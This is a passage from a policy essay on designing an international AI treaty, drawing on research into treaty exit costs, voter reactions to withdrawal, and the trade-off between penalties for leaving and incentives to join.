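National bodies might be more acceptable than an international agency. A country's own safety institute could inspect its companies and share the results, but foreign governments would have little reason to trust it, especially after a hostile government had replaced its staff. For nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia instead sent their own officials to inspect each other's sites. American officials inspecting Chinese data centres would be easier to defend in an election than officials of an international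 agency, but the Chinese officials inspecting data centres in Texas in return would be much harder to defend.

Support also rose with the number of members. An agreement with 80 countries was 9 points more popular than one with 20, and an agreement with 160 was 15 points more popular. This counts against starting with a small group, though less strongly because size mattered less to people who were lukewarm about climate cooperation. Among them, having 160 members instead of 20 added only about 9 points, compared with 20 points among supporters of cooperation. Nordhaus's theory is also less discouraging for AI than for climate. He finds that without outside penalties, only groups of two or three similar countries are stable. Groups that small would leave most emissions uncontrolled but could cover nearly all frontier AI.

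Starting with a small group means there are fewer governments to persuade, and other countries could join later. But starting small would not reduce the risk from the two indispensable members. If a hundred more countries signed, leaving might be more embarrassing for the United States, but none of them could replace it.

Good treaty design has a limited effect on public support. In *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013), better terms won majorities for hypothetical agreements in the three European countries, but raised American support only from 29 to 47 per cent. Respondents also compared the agreements in private, without hearing a politician call one of them a betrayal.

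### What leaving costs a country

A country that leaves a treaty may find it harder to make other treaties. Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty. He compared the remaining members with similar states outside that treaty, counting how often each group later ratified other treaties to which the departing state belonged. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members made 7.9 per cent fewer of these ratifications. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368.

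States outside the abandoned treaty did not change their behaviour, although they knew about the exit too. Schmidt concludes that exit damages relations with particular partners more than it damages a country's general reputation. The effect was larger when a major power left or the treaty was prominent. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while exits from environmental and human rights treaties reduced it much less. Leaving an AI treaty could therefore harm the United States more than leaving the Paris Agreement has, because the other members would see the treaty as a security matter.

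France's withdrawal in 1966 from NATO's agreement on foreign troops shows how partners react. When President Charles de Gaulle said that American troops must leave, Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, asked whether that included those buried in military cemeteries. Some American and West German officials wanted to punish France in later negotiations. But NATO members' ratifications of agreements with France had recovered by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death.

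An average loss of 7.9 per cent is unlikely to deter a hostile government. The loss arrives slowly, which leaves much of it to later governments. A leader who thinks that international agreements serve a corrupt elite might also see having fewer of them as a benefit. The study omits bilateral treaties, which matter a great deal for AI, and counts ratifications without measuring how much each treaty required.

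#### Whether voters punish an exit

Voters could deter a leader from leaving a treaty by punishing an exit at the next election, but leaders can also change what their voters think. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe surveys on this in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). In early January 2025, before Trump's inauguration, they told some Americans that experts expected the country to leave the Paris Agreement, and others that it would probably stay or that the outcome was uncertain. Those told to expect an exit supported the agreement less, especially if they were Republicans.

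After Trump announced the exit, the researchers questioned some of the same people again and found that Republican support for the agreement had fallen by 9.3 points. Unlike the January experiment, this was a simple comparison over time, so other events in those weeks may have contributed. In a similar survey in Argentina, people supported the agreement less when told that their own country might leave, but news of the American exit made no meaningful difference. A withdrawal seems to persuade a leader's own followers far more than people in other countries.

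Leaving can also win votes. In four American survey experiments, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that candidates who proposed leaving a flawed international organisation gained support among Republicans and lost it among Democrats. Presenting an exit as good for the national interest made it more popular, mainly among independents. Many respondents still preferred to stay in organisations they knew were imperfect. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) found that American candidates may lose votes by playing down climate pledges. A hostile leader therefore takes some risk, but mostly with voters outside the leader's own party, so a president who can win without those voters risks little.

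### Deterring exit without deterring entry

Penalties for leaving a treaty also make joining it less attractive. Suppose that with easy exit there is a 60 per cent chance that both the United States and China join, and each then has a one-in-four risk of leaving per term. The chance that neither leaves over three terms is about 18 per cent, so the chance that the treaty starts and lasts that long is 60 per cent of 18 per cent, or about 11 per cent. Now suppose that heavy penalties cut each country's risk of leaving to one in ten, but also cut the chance that both join to 20 per cent. The chance that neither leaves rises to 53 per cent, but the chance that the treaty starts and lasts is 20 per cent of that, again about 11 per cent. In this example, penalties help only if they reduce the chance of joining by less than about two-thirds.

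Heavy penalties would also strengthen the populist case against the treaty. A president who wanted to leave could truthfully tell voters that foreigners would punish them for the way they had voted. Bechtel and Scheve's respondents disliked heavy penalties even for countries that missed their targets. Support fell by 2 points when the penalty was medium and by 5 when it was high. A government deterred from leaving by penalties may also stay and obstruct the treaty.

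What a country loses by leaving could make some difference. The draft superintelligence treaty would make a departing country give up its large chip clusters, which looks like a punishment. A departing country could instead lose only what the other members had been giving it, such as prompt warnings of accidents or favourable access to chips. Voters might find that fairer, particularly if their own legislature had approved the terms and could reconsider them on a set date. But these terms would give the United States little reason to stay, because it could replace most of what it gets from other countries on AI.

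The main exception is China's restraint. If the United States left the treaty, China would be free to train whatever it liked. No other country would have to impose this as a penalty, so an American president could hardly call it foreign interference. That prospect would deter a government that feared Chinese AI or the technology itself, but not one that believed the danger was imaginary and that the United States would win the race.
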